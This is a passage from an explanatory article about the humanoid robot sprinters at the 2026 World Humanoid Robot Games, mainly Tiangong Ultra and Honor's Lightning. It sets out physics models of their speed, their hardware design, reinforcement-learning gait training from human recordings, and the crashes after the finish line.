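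The calculation for Tiangong Ultra assumes a V of 17 metres per second and no delay at the start. At that speed, 100 metres would take 5.88 seconds, so accelerating accounts for the other 2.76 of its 8.64 seconds. Solving the distance formula gives a τ of about 2.9 seconds, twice Bolt's. In the model, the robot leads for about the first two metres because Bolt takes time to react. Bolt then passes it and is about 1.3 metres ahead after three seconds. The robot catches him at 4.6 seconds, after roughly 39 metres, and he still has nearly 12 metres to run when it finishes.

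This illustration depends heavily on the assumed top speed of 17 metres per second. With a top speed of 16, the robot must have accelerated faster to finish in the same time, and it catches Bolt at about 26 metres. With 15, Bolt never leads. A delay at the start would make the robot catch Bolt later. If an operator took 0.2 seconds to send the start command, a robot with a top speed of 17 would catch him at about 43 metres.

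The evidence about the two robots fits a high top speed for Tiangong Ultra better than a low one. Honor said Lightning peaked at 14.5 m/s in its 9.32-second practice run, and Guo Yijie of X-Humanoid said Tiangong Ultra had a higher top speed than Lightning but accelerated more slowly. The model gives Lightning a starting acceleration of a little under 6 m/s² in that practice run. It gives Tiangong Ultra 5.8 m/s² if its top speed was 17 m/s, but 7.5 m/s² if its top speed was 15 m/s. The lower top speed would mean that Tiangong Ultra accelerated much faster than Lightning at the start, which is hard to reconcile with Guo's remark and with reports that Tiangong Ultra came from behind. However, its start improved between the heat and the final, so this evidence cannot settle what its top speed was.

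The model also doesn't allow for slowing down, though Bolt slowed slightly towards the end, as all human sprinters do.

### Machine times since 2022

Machines have been faster than people for well over a century, so outrunning a person is not obviously an achievement for a robot. In its commentary on the opening night, Xinhua concedes that cars and bullet trains do so easily, but argues that the hard part is moving like a human. If that is the achievement, Tiangong Ultra is better compared with earlier legged robots than with Bolt.

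In May 2022 Cassie, a robot from Oregon State University, set a Guinness World Record for two-legged robots by running 100 metres in 24.73 seconds. Cassie was essentially a pair of legs, with no arms or head, so it might not have met the Games' definition of a humanoid. It started from standing and returned to standing without falling, which the sprinters of 2026 could not do. Three years after Cassie's run, Tiangong Ultra ran the distance in 21.50 seconds, 13 per cent quicker, and a year later it cut its own time by 60 per cent to 8.64 seconds.

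In February 2026, Zhejiang University and the Shanghai company JingShi Technology presented Bolt, a 175-centimetre, 75-kilogram humanoid with a peak speed of 10 metres per second. China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026) took the figure from the developers, who called Bolt the fastest full-size running robot in the world. Tiangong Ultra's average speed over 100 metres in August, including the standing start, was higher than Bolt's peak.

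Lightning's half-marathon followed on 19 April, in 50 minutes 26 seconds. That was almost seven minutes faster than Kiplimo's official record, faster than the run in Barcelona that World Athletics rejected, and less than a third of Tiangong Ultra's winning time a year earlier. Another Honor robot, under remote control, finished first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, according to Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026), which carries AP's report. But the scoring favoured robots that navigated by themselves, as about 40 per cent of the field did, so Lightning won the title. Honor's robots also took the next two places, in about 51 and 53 minutes.

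Honor's remote-controlled robot was about 4 per cent faster than its autonomous one. This is a rough indication of how much autonomy slowed a robot at the time, though some of the difference may have had other causes, since the two were separate machines.

Two makers published sprint figures shortly before the Games. Unitree released a video on 17 August of a robot nicknamed "Superman", with 85-centimetre legs and a top speed of 12.66 metres per second, according to Yicai. That is slightly above Bolt's peak. Honor then announced that Lightning had run 9.32 seconds in practice.

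Lightning's best time in competition, 8.94 seconds, supports Honor's figure. Unitree did not achieve comparable results. Yicai's *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing* (2026) reports that a Unitree robot took 12.41 seconds in the opening heat and that the company had won no medals in the track events up to 24 August. It is unclear whether that robot was "Superman". If it was, a machine with a higher top speed than Bolt's finished nearly three seconds slower than he did, either because it took too long to reach that speed or because it could not hold it in a race.

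## The body: motors, legs and battery

A runner's speed is the length of its steps multiplied by the number it takes per second. Usain Bolt ran his record 100 metres in 41 steps, which averaged 2.44 metres. Tiangong Ultra appears to have taken more than 50 in its 9.39-second heat, according to a Reuters review of the race video in AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), so its steps averaged less than 2 metres. The robot stood still for almost a second at the start, apparently because it had missed the signal, and then covered the distance in about 8.4 seconds, taking roughly six steps a second compared with Bolt's 4.3.

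Park Suhan, a robotics professor at Kwangwoon University in South Korea, told Reuters that this gait seemed to reflect the strengths of the robot's motors rather than an effort to copy human sprinting. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, thought the short steps could also help with balance, since a robot that strides too wide will fall.

### What limits a runner's speed

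While a foot is on the ground, the leg has to push hard enough to hold the body up and drive it forward. It then has to swing forward in time for its next landing. *How Can Biomechanics Improve Physical Preparation and Performance in Paralympic Athletes?* explains that pushing harder lengthens the steps. A shorter ground contact or a quicker swing raises the step rate.

Pushing gets harder with speed because the body passes over the foot sooner. Suppose the body travels a distance L while one foot is down. At speed v, the contact lasts L/v seconds. With f steps a second, each step lasts 1/f seconds, and for the rest of that time both feet are in the air. The foot's average upward force F has to exceed the weight W by enough to make up for the time in the air, so F × L/v = W × 1/f. Rearranging gives:

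v = f × L × F/W

A runner can therefore go faster by stepping more often, by having longer legs (which increase L), or by pushing harder relative to its weight. If L is one metre, about the length of a long leg, a robot running at 12 metres per second with six steps a second must push with twice its weight during each 0.083-second contact. At 17 metres per second, which Baptista reports Tiangong Ultra can exceed, the same step rate would require 2.8 times its weight. For a 75-kilogram robot, that is about 2,100 newtons during a contact of less than 0.06 seconds.

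The biomechanist Peter Weyand and his colleagues showed that faster human runners mainly push harder on the ground and do not move their legs through the air much faster, according to the review *Pioneers and paradigms in sprint science*. Tiangong Ultra, by contrast, beat Bolt's time by taking more steps per second, though its steps were shorter than his on average.

### What X-Humanoid changed

Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, listed the joints first among the main hardware changes in his interview with Cheng. X-Humanoid designs the joints itself and has tuned them for torque (turning force) and rotational speed. Guo Yijie told 新京报 that both had risen sharply since 2025, though neither man gave figures. Power is torque multiplied by speed, so raising both takes a more powerful motor, whereas gearing can only trade one for the other.

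Motors have an advantage over muscles. Park Hae-won, who leads the humanoid laboratory at the South Korean university KAIST, told Reuters that an electric motor simply creates rotation and can sit right at the joint, whereas a muscle has to pull and extend. But the muscles, tendons and joints in human legs absorb force at each landing and return some of it. A robot without comparable springs has to supply that energy from its battery.

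Tang also mentioned aluminium-magnesium alloy. Such alloys have about a third of the density of steel but also about a third of its stiffness, so parts often have to be thicker, which offsets some of the weight saving. According to AsiaOne, X-Humanoid also redesigned parts of the torso and waist to cut weight and reduce the effort of moving the body. With a lower W in the formula, the same push produces more speed.

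X-Humanoid also moved the heavier joints up the legs. Tang did not explain how. A common method is to mount the knee or ankle motor higher up and drive the joint through a rod or belt.

The benefit comes from the leg's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to start or stop a rotation. A small mass m at a distance r from the hip has a moment of inertia of

I = mr²

Adding one kilogram near the ankle, 0.9 metres from the hip, increases the leg's moment of inertia about the hip by 0.81 kg·m², compared with 0.09 kg·m² if the kilogram is 0.3 metres from the hip. At six steps a second, each leg has about a quarter of a second to swing forward. Swinging the added kilogram smoothly through 90 degrees in that time takes a peak hip torque of about 100 newton-metres if it is near the ankle and 11 if it is at 0.3 metres. These figures treat the leg as a rigid rod. Bending the knee brings the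 shin and foot closer to the hip, which reduces the torque.

Finally, Tang described a battery that can release a very large current in an instant. Supplying that current is harder than storing enough energy for a sprint. At 17 metres per second, a 75-kilogram robot has about 11 kilojoules of kinetic energy, or 3 watt-hours, a fraction of what a phone battery holds. The robot uses more than that because it has to speed up and stop each leg several times a second. A motor's torque rises with its current, and when all the leg joints draw a high current together, the battery's voltage sags, which lowers the speed the motors can reach.

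### Heavy legs and a slow start

Tang's account of lighter lower limbs explained how the design had improved, whereas Guo, who said heavier legs held Tiangong Ultra back at the start, was apparently comparing the robot with its rivals. Moving a joint up the leg also doesn't reduce the leg's total weight. A one-kilogram motor is much easier to swing near the hip than near the ankle, but the robot still has to accelerate the same kilogram down the track. A leg with a light lower part can therefore still be heavy overall, particularly if it contains more powerful motors.

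Leg weight is probably only part of the explanation. Joints geared for high speed have less torque at the start, just as a car in high gear pulls away slowly. Guo said the robot could keep gaining speed after passing 10 metres per second, which would fit such gearing. But neither Guo nor Tang mentioned gear ratios, so this is only a guess.

The robot also loses time by starting upright. Human sprinters push off from starting blocks, which let them apply force horizontally. Iain Hunter, an exercise scientist at Brigham Young University who also works with USA Track and Field, told Reuters that robots could get a lot faster with blocks. He estimated that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds before Tiangong Ultra. If he was judging the opening heat, about half of that gap came from the robot's late reaction and the rest from slow acceleration.

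### Heat and broken parts

Matt Bundle, a biomechanics expert at the University of Montana, told Reuters that Tiangong Ultra did not appear to slow over the last 20 metres, where even world-class sprinters slow down. The video of its heat shows it holding its top speed through the final stage.

The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces roughly four times as much heat. The leg motors need power even to keep the robot from collapsing, because several leg joints must continuously generate torque against gravity, as X-Humanoid explained in *Androids Will Run Faster Than Usain Bolt Next Year, Expert Says* (Peng, 2025). The metal of the motors can absorb much of the heat during a nine-second run, but the cooling system has to carry it away over 1,500 metres or a half-marathon.

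Repeated landings also wear out the structure, because each one can enlarge tiny cracks in the metal. At two metres a step, a robot lands 50 times in 100 metres, 750 times in 1,500 metres and more than 10,000 times in a half-marathon. Many steels can take small repeated loads indefinitely, but most aluminium alloys cannot. Carveth quotes Guo telling Xinhua that fast running over long distances would expose problems with structural fatigue, joint cooling and drivetrain durability.

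Some parts failed much sooner. "Legs broke, waists broke," Guo told Baptista about the robot's earlier development. A running robot's waist carries a large twisting load. As one leg swings forward and the other back, they turn the pelvis, and the waist has to pass that twist to the trunk. Guo did not say whether the waists broke before or after the redesign. If they broke before it, X-Humanoid was trying to take weight out of a part that had already proved breakable.

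### How rival robots differ

Lightning's design relies more on long legs. In April, Honor test engineer Du Xiaodi told AP that the team had modelled the robot on outstanding human athletes and given it legs about 95 centimetres long, as Fortune reported. IT之家's *荣耀机器人闪电百米跑出9秒32，打破人类记录* (2026) summarises the changes for the Games that Gao Shiming, who works on robot perception at Honor, later described. Honor added 10 centimetres to the legs, changed the proportion of thigh to shin, removed weight from the structure and gave the joints more torque and a faster response.

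The formula for v shows why Honor made several of these changes together. Legs that are 10.5 per cent longer raise L by about the same proportion, and speed rises with it if the step rate and the relative force stay the same. But a given mass at the foot becomes 22 per cent harder to swing, because its moment of inertia rises with the square of its distance from the hip. Without lighter parts or stronger joints, the step rate would probably fall and cancel some of the gain.

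Lightning's joints have a peak torque of up to 400 newton-metres, according to 快科技's *荣耀晒闪电机器人最新战报* (2026). In the example above, one kilogram near the ankle would use a quarter of that torque.

Lightning also has liquid cooling, which keeps its motors from overheating and losing speed on long runs. This made it an obvious choice for the half-marathon that Lightning won in April, but it probably helps much less in a single 100-metre race, where the pump and coolant also add weight to accelerate. Du called the cooling system largely in-house, but 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人“闪电”百米8.94秒再破人类纪录，“元气仔”包揽小型组前四* (2026) reports that Honor developed it jointly with Lens Technology, a Chinese supplier of phone parts. The same report counts 132 kinds of core metal parts in the robot's main moving units.

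| Robot | Height | Weight | Leg length | Reported top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra (X-Humanoid) | 1.80 m | 75 kg | – | over 17 m/s |
| Lightning (Honor) | 1.69 m, with its earlier legs | – | 1.05 m | 14.5 m/s |
| "Superman" (Unitree) | – | – | 0.85 m | 12.66 m/s |
| Bolt (Zhejiang University and JingShi) | 1.75 m | 75 kg | – | 10 m/s |

The robot Bolt weighs the same as Tiangong Ultra and is only slightly shorter, but its reported top speed is far lower. Size and weight therefore explain little of the difference in speed, which must come mostly from the motors, weight distribution and software. Unitree spent just over three months on "Superman" and, Yicai reported, expected to make many more improvements.

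Lightning finished the 100-metre final in 8.83 seconds, according to 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026), a short item that also promotes Honor's new phones. Tiangong Ultra's lead over Lightning had grown from 0.08 seconds in the earlier rounds to 0.19 seconds. This does not prove that powerful joints are better than long legs, because the two robots also ran different software.

### Tiangong Ultra's height and weight

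Published weights for Tiangong Ultra differ by more than 20 kilograms. Baptista gives 75 kilograms, while two Chinese technology sites give 52 (IT之家's *38.15秒跑完400米，天工队夺得本届人形机器人运动会首金*, 2026) and 55 (快科技's report on the semi-final). Both sites put its height at 1.8 metres.

The best weight figure for the robot that raced in 2026 is 75 kilograms. Baptista visited X-Humanoid's workshop and interviewed Guo after the Games, whereas the two sites gave their figures as background, alongside the robot's 2025 half-marathon win, and may well have taken them from a description of the earlier version. *UBTECH-backed robot triumphs in historic half-marathon* (2025) already gave the height as 180 centimetres in April 2025, so the height in the table may also be old, though there is no sign that it has changed much.

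If the 2025 robot really weighed 52 or 55 kilograms, it gained at least 20 kilograms while its engineers were trying to make it lighter. More powerful motors and a high-current battery could account for part of the increase, which is consistent with Guo's remark about heavy legs. The lower figures may also leave out the battery.

### How much faster this body could run

Guo thinks Tiangong Ultra could approach eight seconds before its hardware becomes a major constraint, according to Open Magazine's *What's next for TianGong Ultra, the Chinese robot that outran Usain Bolt?* (2026). The magazine credits the estimate to Reuters, but the version of Baptista's story that American radio stations carried does not include it, so it is less certain than Guo's other remarks.

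Tiangong Ultra's winning time fell by 0.75 seconds in four days, while the team was changing the robot's trained running programs but, as far as anyone has reported, not its design. Better software could plausibly save another 0.64 seconds.

But the body would have to do much more to run 100 metres in eight seconds. In the simple speed model used earlier to compare the robot with Usain Bolt, a robot with a top speed of 17 metres per second would have to accelerate about a third harder at the start. If it kept the same time constant, it would need a top speed of nearly 19 metres per second, and each foot would be on the ground for little more than 0.05 seconds per step.

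## How the robot learned to run

Tiangong Ultra learned to run through a method that Tang Jian, X-Humanoid's chief technology officer, calls imitation reinforcement learning. Tang told Cheng that engineers record people running, jumping, dancing or boxing, and a training system uses the recordings to teach the robot through repeated practice. Nobody at X-Humanoid wrote out how each joint should move during a stride. The robot may move much like the person, or in a way that no person would. Tang said that this is now the usual approach to motion control.

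X-Humanoid's engineers have described their method only in outline, but two other teams that trained fast humanoids in 2026 published the details of their systems. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the robot maker Noetix Robotics and Tsinghua University on a 1.8-metre humanoid that ran 100 metres in 14 seconds. *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports training Unitree's G1, a much smaller robot, to run at 6 metres per second. Tiangong Ultra is far faster than either robot, and X-Humanoid's settings may differ a great deal from those in the two papers.

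UBTech's *RL-based Gait Training and Deployment Guide* is probably closer to X-Humanoid's own practice. It explains how to train the Walker TienKung, a full-size humanoid that shares the Tiangong name, and the software includes a control kit named after X-Humanoid. However, the guide covers ordinary walking and running, not the programs used for racing.

### Fitting a human stride to a robot's body

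A motion recording captures a person's pose many times a second. A robot cannot copy the joint angles directly, because its limbs have different proportions and it has fewer joints, which bend less far. Software therefore finds the robot pose closest to the human one in each frame, a step called retargeting.

Wei and colleagues used just five sequences of walking, jogging and running, 14 seconds in all, which they fitted to the robot. They then kept only the data for the ten joints in the hips, knees, ankles, shoulders and elbows that matter most for running straight ahead, and filtered out the noise. Huang and colleagues used 268 seconds of recordings, which also included standing and turning on the spot.

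The fastest of Wei and colleagues' five sequences reached 3.4 metres per second. To go faster, they trained a separate network on how joint movements change as strides become more frequent, and extended the pattern up to 6 metres per second. X-Humanoid had to solve a harder version of this problem because Tiangong Ultra's top speed is well beyond any human's, which leaves the robot no human example to imitate at its highest speeds.

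### What the policy receives and puts out

The motion-control policy is a neural network. In Huang and colleagues' robot it runs 50 times a second, and each time it receives 63 numbers:

| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate | 3 |
| Commanded skill (standing, turning on the spot, walking or running) | 4 |
| Rate at which the trunk is rotating | 3 |
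| Tilt of the trunk | 2 |
| Angles of the 17 joints | 17 |
| Speeds of the 17 joints | 17 |
| The policy's previous output | 17 |

The list does not include the robot's actual forward speed, so the policy has to infer it from the movement of the joints and trunk. One set of readings is not enough for that, so the policy receives the last ten sets, which cover a fifth of a second. In simulation, a plain network that took in all ten sets as one long list levelled off near 6 metres per second, while networks designed to handle sequences reached 6.5.

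X-Humanoid seems to have used a similar method for the 2025 half-marathon. Assembly Magazine, a trade publication, calls it "state memory-based predictive reinforcement imitation learning", and "state memory" suggests that the policy drew on past readings.

The output is a target angle for each of the 17 joints. A simpler controller then turns each target into a torque:

τ = k(q* − q) − dω

Here q* is the target angle, q is the actual angle and ω is the joint's speed. The stiffness k makes the motor pull the joint towards the target like a spring, and the damping d resists fast movement. Tang says engineers must adjust both settings for every type of body. The joint often doesn't reach its target. If the policy sets a target that would put the foot below the ground, the leg pushes against the ground, which drives the robot forward.

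A policy that produces 50 outputs a second would give a robot taking six steps a second only about eight outputs per step. About four of those would come while the foot is on the ground at 12 metres per second, and about three at 17 metres per second. X-Humanoid has not disclosed its policy's output rate, which may be higher.

### Rewarding speed, balance and likeness

At the start of training, the network's outputs are close to random and the simulated robot falls over. The network improves by trial and error. Huang and colleagues ran 32,768 simulated robots at once on eight graphics cards, and a full run took about 15 hours. After each batch of practice, the training algorithm identifies which actions led to a higher score than expected and adjusts the network to make them more likely. It limits how far the network can change in one update, because a large change could undo earlier progress.

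The score is called the reward. A simple one for running might be

R = 5S + B + L

where S is a score for speed, B for balance and L for likeness to the recording. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and the multipliers set how much it counts. The speed score could be S = e^(−(v − v*)²), where v is the robot's speed and v* is the commanded speed, both in metres per second. It equals 1 when the two match and falls quickly as they move apart.

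Suppose the command is 10 metres per second, and training has produced two ways of running. One looks human but reaches only 9.5 metres per second. It scores 0.78 for speed, 0.9 for balance and 0.9 for likeness, and speed has a weight of 5, so its reward is 5 × 0.78 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 5.7. The other looks odd but reaches the full 10 metres per second. It scores 1 for speed, 0.8 for balance and 0.3 for likeness, so its reward is 5 × 1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 6.1, and training favours it. If the engineers triple the weight on likeness, the human-looking gait scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.7. Their choice of weights determines which gait training favours, even though they never describe either one to the robot.

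Real reward functions have more terms, and Huang and colleagues list 21 besides likeness. Matching the commanded speed has a weight of 5, compared with 1 for keeping the trunk upright, and there are penalties for sliding feet, jerky commands and wasted energy. UBTech's software and the humanoid control system described in *Trinity* (2025) also include a reward for the rhythm of each foot's steps.

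The algorithm adds up rewards over time, counting later ones slightly less. In Huang and colleagues' system, a reward's weight falls by 1 per cent with each step of a fiftieth of a second, so a reward one second away still counts for 61 per cent of its full value. A lunge that gains speed now but causes a fall a second later therefore scores badly.

According to UBTech's guide, a robot rewarded only for staying upright, matching the target speed and saving energy often learns a stiff, shaky gait that satisfies all three goals. Engineers therefore also reward likeness to a recording of natural movement, which is much easier to supply than a written description of everything that makes movement natural.

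Researchers commonly measure likeness in two ways. Wei and colleagues compare the robot's joint angles directly with a reference stride. Huang and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the robot's movements from the recordings, and reward the robot more when that network scores its movements as closer to the recorded ones. This method doesn't prescribe the exact angle of every joint at every moment. But when they trained one network on all the recordings, the robot barely turned on the spot, rotating at 0.08 radians per second instead of the commanded 0.6, because standing still was also human-like and received about the same style reward. Training a separate network for each skill solved the problem.

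Training also has to begin at low speeds. Wei and colleagues raised the commanded speed in stages. When they set high speeds from the start, the robot reached only 4.5 metres per second.

### From the simulator to the track

A simulator computes movement from a simplified model of the robot and the ground. On a real robot, motors respond late, gears rub, soles slip, and the weight never exactly matches the design. A policy trained in only one simulation can come to depend on details that are wrong in reality.

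The usual remedy is to vary the simulated world. Huang and colleagues varied the ground friction and motor properties, changed the mass of the robot's trunk by up to 5 kilograms, and moved its centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres. They also delayed the motors' response by up to 20 milliseconds, in which time a robot running at 10 metres per second travels 20 centimetres. Every five to ten seconds, the simulator gave the robot a sudden push. A policy that scores well under all these conditions cannot depend on any one of them, and the real robot's properties are likely to lie within the simulated ranges.

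X-Humanoid also trains its robots to handle disturbances. Guo Yijie told Zhang and Chen (2026) that the robots practise recovering their balance and getting up after a fall (*Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). He was discussing the obstacle race, so it is less clear how much of this training went into the sprint programs. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed that a single policy can learn to walk, run and get up using three human recordings (*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*).

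With this kind of preparation, simulation can predict a real robot's speed very well. Commanded to run at 6 metres per second, Wei and colleagues' robot averaged 5.96 in simulation and 5.91 in reality. That may not hold near the motors' limits. *FORGE* (2026) reports running at 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 2.8 on the real robot. The team did not attempt the faster run on hardware because it came close to what the motors could deliver.

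In simulation, Huang and colleagues' robot recovered from every push when running at 5.5 metres per second. At 6.5 metres per second, it recovered from 72 per cent of sideways pushes and only 56 per cent of backward ones. They attribute the drop to the motors already being near their torque limits, which left little force for corrections.

Varying the simulation more widely also limits speed, because the policy must be able to cope with slippery ground and slow motors. A policy trained for a narrow range of conditions can run closer to the robot's limit, so a team chasing a record has a reason to accept the narrower range. X-Humanoid has not disclosed which range it chose.

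Engineers therefore test a new policy in steps. Under UBTech's guide, they first run it in a second simulator, which can expose behaviour that depends on the quirks of the first. They then try it on the robot, which hangs from a safety rope while someone stands ready at the emergency stop. If the robot behaves differently from the simulation, they correct the model and train again.

### Three running programs

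Tiangong Ultra came to the Games with three running strategies, all trained in simulation. Baptista describes one as proven and the other two as faster in theory but less tested. The team used a different strategy in each round and, according to Open Magazine, used all three over the competition.

Neither account specifies which program ran when. Beginning with the proven one would have made sense, because a fall in the heats could have ended the team's competition, while a very fast time there earned no medal. The times dropped from 9.39 to 8.86 to 8.64 seconds, which fits that order but doesn't prove it, because the team was also improving the start.

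The team had only a day between the semi-final and the final, but that was probably enough to train the new program it tested on the last morning. UBTech's guide gives about 18 hours for a full training run on one graphics card, and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports training a humanoid to walk in a quarter of an hour. Testing was harder to shorten because each trial used a real robot that could fall and break.

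Baptista does not explain why this program worked in trials but failed on the competition track. The track may have been softer or more slippery than the test surface, or the navigation may have worked differently in the venue. Either difference would matter more for a program that ran close to the robot's limits. If the team did use all three of its original strategies, one of those produced the 8.64-second run, not the new program.

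The differences between individual robots are easier to explain. Two copies of Tiangong Ultra can have slightly different motors, joint friction and sensor alignment, and repairs between races would have added more variation. Randomised training should cover such differences, because each simulated robot is also slightly different. The engineers still had trouble with differences between the copies, which suggests that the fast programs had little margin for error, or that the real robots varied more than the simulated ones.

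It is hard to determine how much of the speed came from software. Beijing News (新京报) reports that Guo attributed the rise in the joints' torque and speed mainly to better learning algorithms and training, but that he also credited more powerful motors. These explanations are compatible, because training can teach a robot to use more of what its motors can do, though it cannot raise their physical limits. The hips and knees of Huang and colleagues' robot worked at about 99 per cent of their torque limits at top speed, so better training could have added very little. But Tiangong Ultra's improvement during the Games suggests that its earlier programs had left some of its strength unused.

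### Staying in lane

The policy keeps the robot running at a given speed in a given direction, but navigation software has to choose the direction, and small errors matter at sprinting speed. A robot that starts in the middle of a 1.22-metre lane and runs one degree off course will have its centre over the line after 35 metres and will be 1.75 metres from the middle of the lane after 100 metres.

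In 2025, many robots drifted off course while using cameras to follow lines. Han Gang explained the map-based replacement in Beijing News' *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026). Before the races, the team made a three-dimensional map of the Ice Ribbon. During a race, a sensor on the robot's head measured its surroundings, and software compared the measurements with the map to find the robot's position to within centimetres. The robot then followed a preplanned path along its lane. The newspaper calls the sensor *leida*, which can mean radar or its laser equivalent, lidar. Lidar is more likely because it is the usual choice for detailed maps of this kind.

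The navigation software still has to convert an error in direction into a command that the policy can follow. In training, Huang and colleagues set the commanded turning rate to half the error per second, up to a fixed maximum, so a robot pointing two degrees off course received a command to turn back at one degree per second. X-Humanoid has not published its own rule for this, but Tang told Phoenix TV that the team had improved the navigation and control systems together.

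Only the start still depended on a person. As in 2025, an operator sent the command to run. Han described two ways of starting. If the navigation software guides the start, the operator holds back the software's instructions so that the robot can accelerate as hard as possible. If the motion-control policy handles the start, the robot takes its first steps some time after the command. The team reduced this lag by training the robot to accelerate and follow a commanded speed better.

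A harder start is also riskier. Wei and colleagues limited how quickly their robot's commanded speed could rise, because sudden acceleration could unbalance it.

### Leaning into bends

Unlike the 100 metres, the 400 and 1,500 metres include bends. Tang told Cheng that Tiangong robots lower their upper bodies in a bend, much as a motorcyclist leans, and can keep running at over 10 metres per second.

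A runner leans because the ground has to push its feet sideways to turn it. If the body stayed upright, this push would tip it towards the outside of the bend. The angle θ that balances the two effects depends on the speed v, the radius r of the bend and gravity g:

tan θ = v²/(gr)

On a 400-metre lap with the same straights as in 2025 and half-circle bends, each bend has a radius of about 28.5 metres. A robot running at 10 metres per second must lean about 20 degrees into the bend. The sideways force on its feet is 36 per cent of the upward force, so the soles need a good grip. A robot that practised only on a floor with perfect grip could slide out of the bend.

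Huang and colleagues found that engineers do not have to program the lean if they reward the right thing. The first option was to reward the robot for turning at the commanded rate, the usual method for walking robots. This fails at high speed because each stride twists the trunk left and right. Above about 4 metres per second, the measured turning rate combines the turn around the bend with this twisting, so the robot loses reward for a movement it needs to run.

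They instead rewarded the direction the whole body was travelling, which changes much more smoothly. In a simulated test at 6.5 metres per second, the robot was commanded to run a circle with a radius of 18.6 metres. With the usual reward, it stayed almost upright and ran a circle with a radius of 146.7 metres. With the new reward, it leaned about 13 degrees and the radius fell to 24.2 metres. The reward contained no term for leaning into the bend, so the robot learned to lean through practice. The formula gives a lean of 10 degrees for a 24.2-metre radius, reasonably close to the 13 degrees measured at the trunk.

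Whether X-Humanoid used a similar reward is unknown. However, Han said that Tiangong Omni also learned its low cornering posture in simulation.

### Omni's "shy" run

Tiangong Omni won the small-group 400 metres with an unusual gait. It held its arms up in front and hardly swung them, as if hiding its face, and Chinese viewers called this the "shy" run. Han compared its side profile to a dinosaur's, with the body and hands forward, the knees close to the ground and the centre of gravity very low.

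Omni's gait came out of training and was not designed by anyone. Tang said the training algorithm gradually settled on this gait because Omni ran faster when it used its arms less and turned its waist more. The team wanted speed and a gold medal, and did not expect the gait to attract attention.

Tang did not explain why the waist worked better, but the trunk's weight is a plausible reason. People swing their arms to cancel much of the twist that their legs give the body. A robot can also cancel the twist by rotating its trunk, which needs to turn only a little because it is much heavier than the arms. Han said of the low posture that the lower Omni's centre of gravity went, the longer its steps became.

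In terms of the worked example, Omni's gait resembles the odd-looking one that wins when likeness carries little weight. Other research supports this reading. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a likeness reward helped a robot learn to walk but restricted its movements in running and jumping, so it omitted the reward for those two. When Wei and colleagues removed their likeness reward, the robot's top speed rose from 5.96 to 6.06 metres per second, while its movements became far less human. The gain is only 1.6 per cent, but it would save about 0.7 seconds in a 45-second race.

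There is probably no single best gait for robots. At very high speeds, Huang and colleagues' robot also stopped resembling its human recordings and lowered its centre of mass, but it swung its arms more rather than less. Even for Omni, the "shy" run is only the fastest gait found in training, and a different body or reward might have produced a different gait.

Tiangong Ultra's posture was at least partly deliberate. Tang told Phoenix TV that the team had lowered the robot's body during running to reduce air resistance, which grows with the square of speed and is nearly three times as great at 17 metres per second as at 10. Engineers can build a preferred posture into the reward. Wei and colleagues, for example, let their robot tilt further forward as it ran faster, up to about 24 degrees at 6 metres per second, and penalised any tilt beyond that.

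Omni's gait also accounts for only part of its speed. Han told Beijing News that the robot had been much slower a month before the Games, and that in that month the team had also made it lighter, more powerful and better cooled.

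## Why the robots could not stop

In the 100-metre final, several robots, including the winning Tiangong Ultra, kept running past the finish line and hit a padded barrier. AP reported that sparks flew and staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers. Almost all the robots left on stretchers.

The opening heat on 22 August had ended in much the same way. Tiangong Ultra lost its balance right after finishing and crashed hard into the barrier, Global Times reported. Lightning also hit the barrier, according to BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026). A Reuters photograph in Prothom Alo's *When robots take the field* (2026) shows one robot on fire beside another fallen machine. The burning robot fell after crossing the line, according to a Getty caption reproduced by Dreier (2026). Neither caption identifies its maker.

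Nobody has published a cause for the fires. A short circuit seems likely, since Tiangong Ultra's battery can release a very large current and a hard impact can crush a cell or cut a cable.

Lightning may have been an exception in the final. The promotional item from 凤凰网科技 that gives its time also describes it standing firm afterwards. AP's wording does not rule this out, but it is unclear whether the robot stopped short of the barrier or steadied itself against it.

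### Accidents before the Games

快科技's *运动会名场面！一机器人高速过弯刹不住撞上配电箱* (2026) describes a robot that failed to slow on a bend while warming up at the Ice Ribbon before the Games began. It ran into a padded electrical box and fell, and sparks flew from its waist. The article does not name the maker, so the robot may not have been a Tiangong Ultra. A short run-off after a finish line cannot explain the accident, because the robot needed to slow down in the middle of a run.

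The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also runs an incident database. Its entry *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists robots losing control, hitting barriers, breaking at the waist and thrashing about during preparations for the Games and for the World Robot Conference in Beijing. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. The summary may describe the same accident in more than one way, so it is not a reliable count of accidents.

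### How far a sprinting robot needs to stop

At 17 metres per second, roughly its top speed, the 75-kilogram Tiangong Ultra has a kinetic energy of

E = ½mv² = ½ × 75 × 17² ≈ 10,800 joules

An object dropped from 14.7 metres (v²/(2g)), roughly the height of a five-storey building, lands at the same speed.

To stop on its feet, the robot has to brake through its soles. The greatest braking force they can provide without slipping is μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between sole and track. The calculation here assumes a μ of 0.8, a reasonable value for rubber on a dry running track. The greatest possible deceleration is then μg, or 7.8 m/s², and the stopping distance is

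d = v²/(2μg) = 17²/(2 × 0.8 × 9.81) ≈ 18.4 metres

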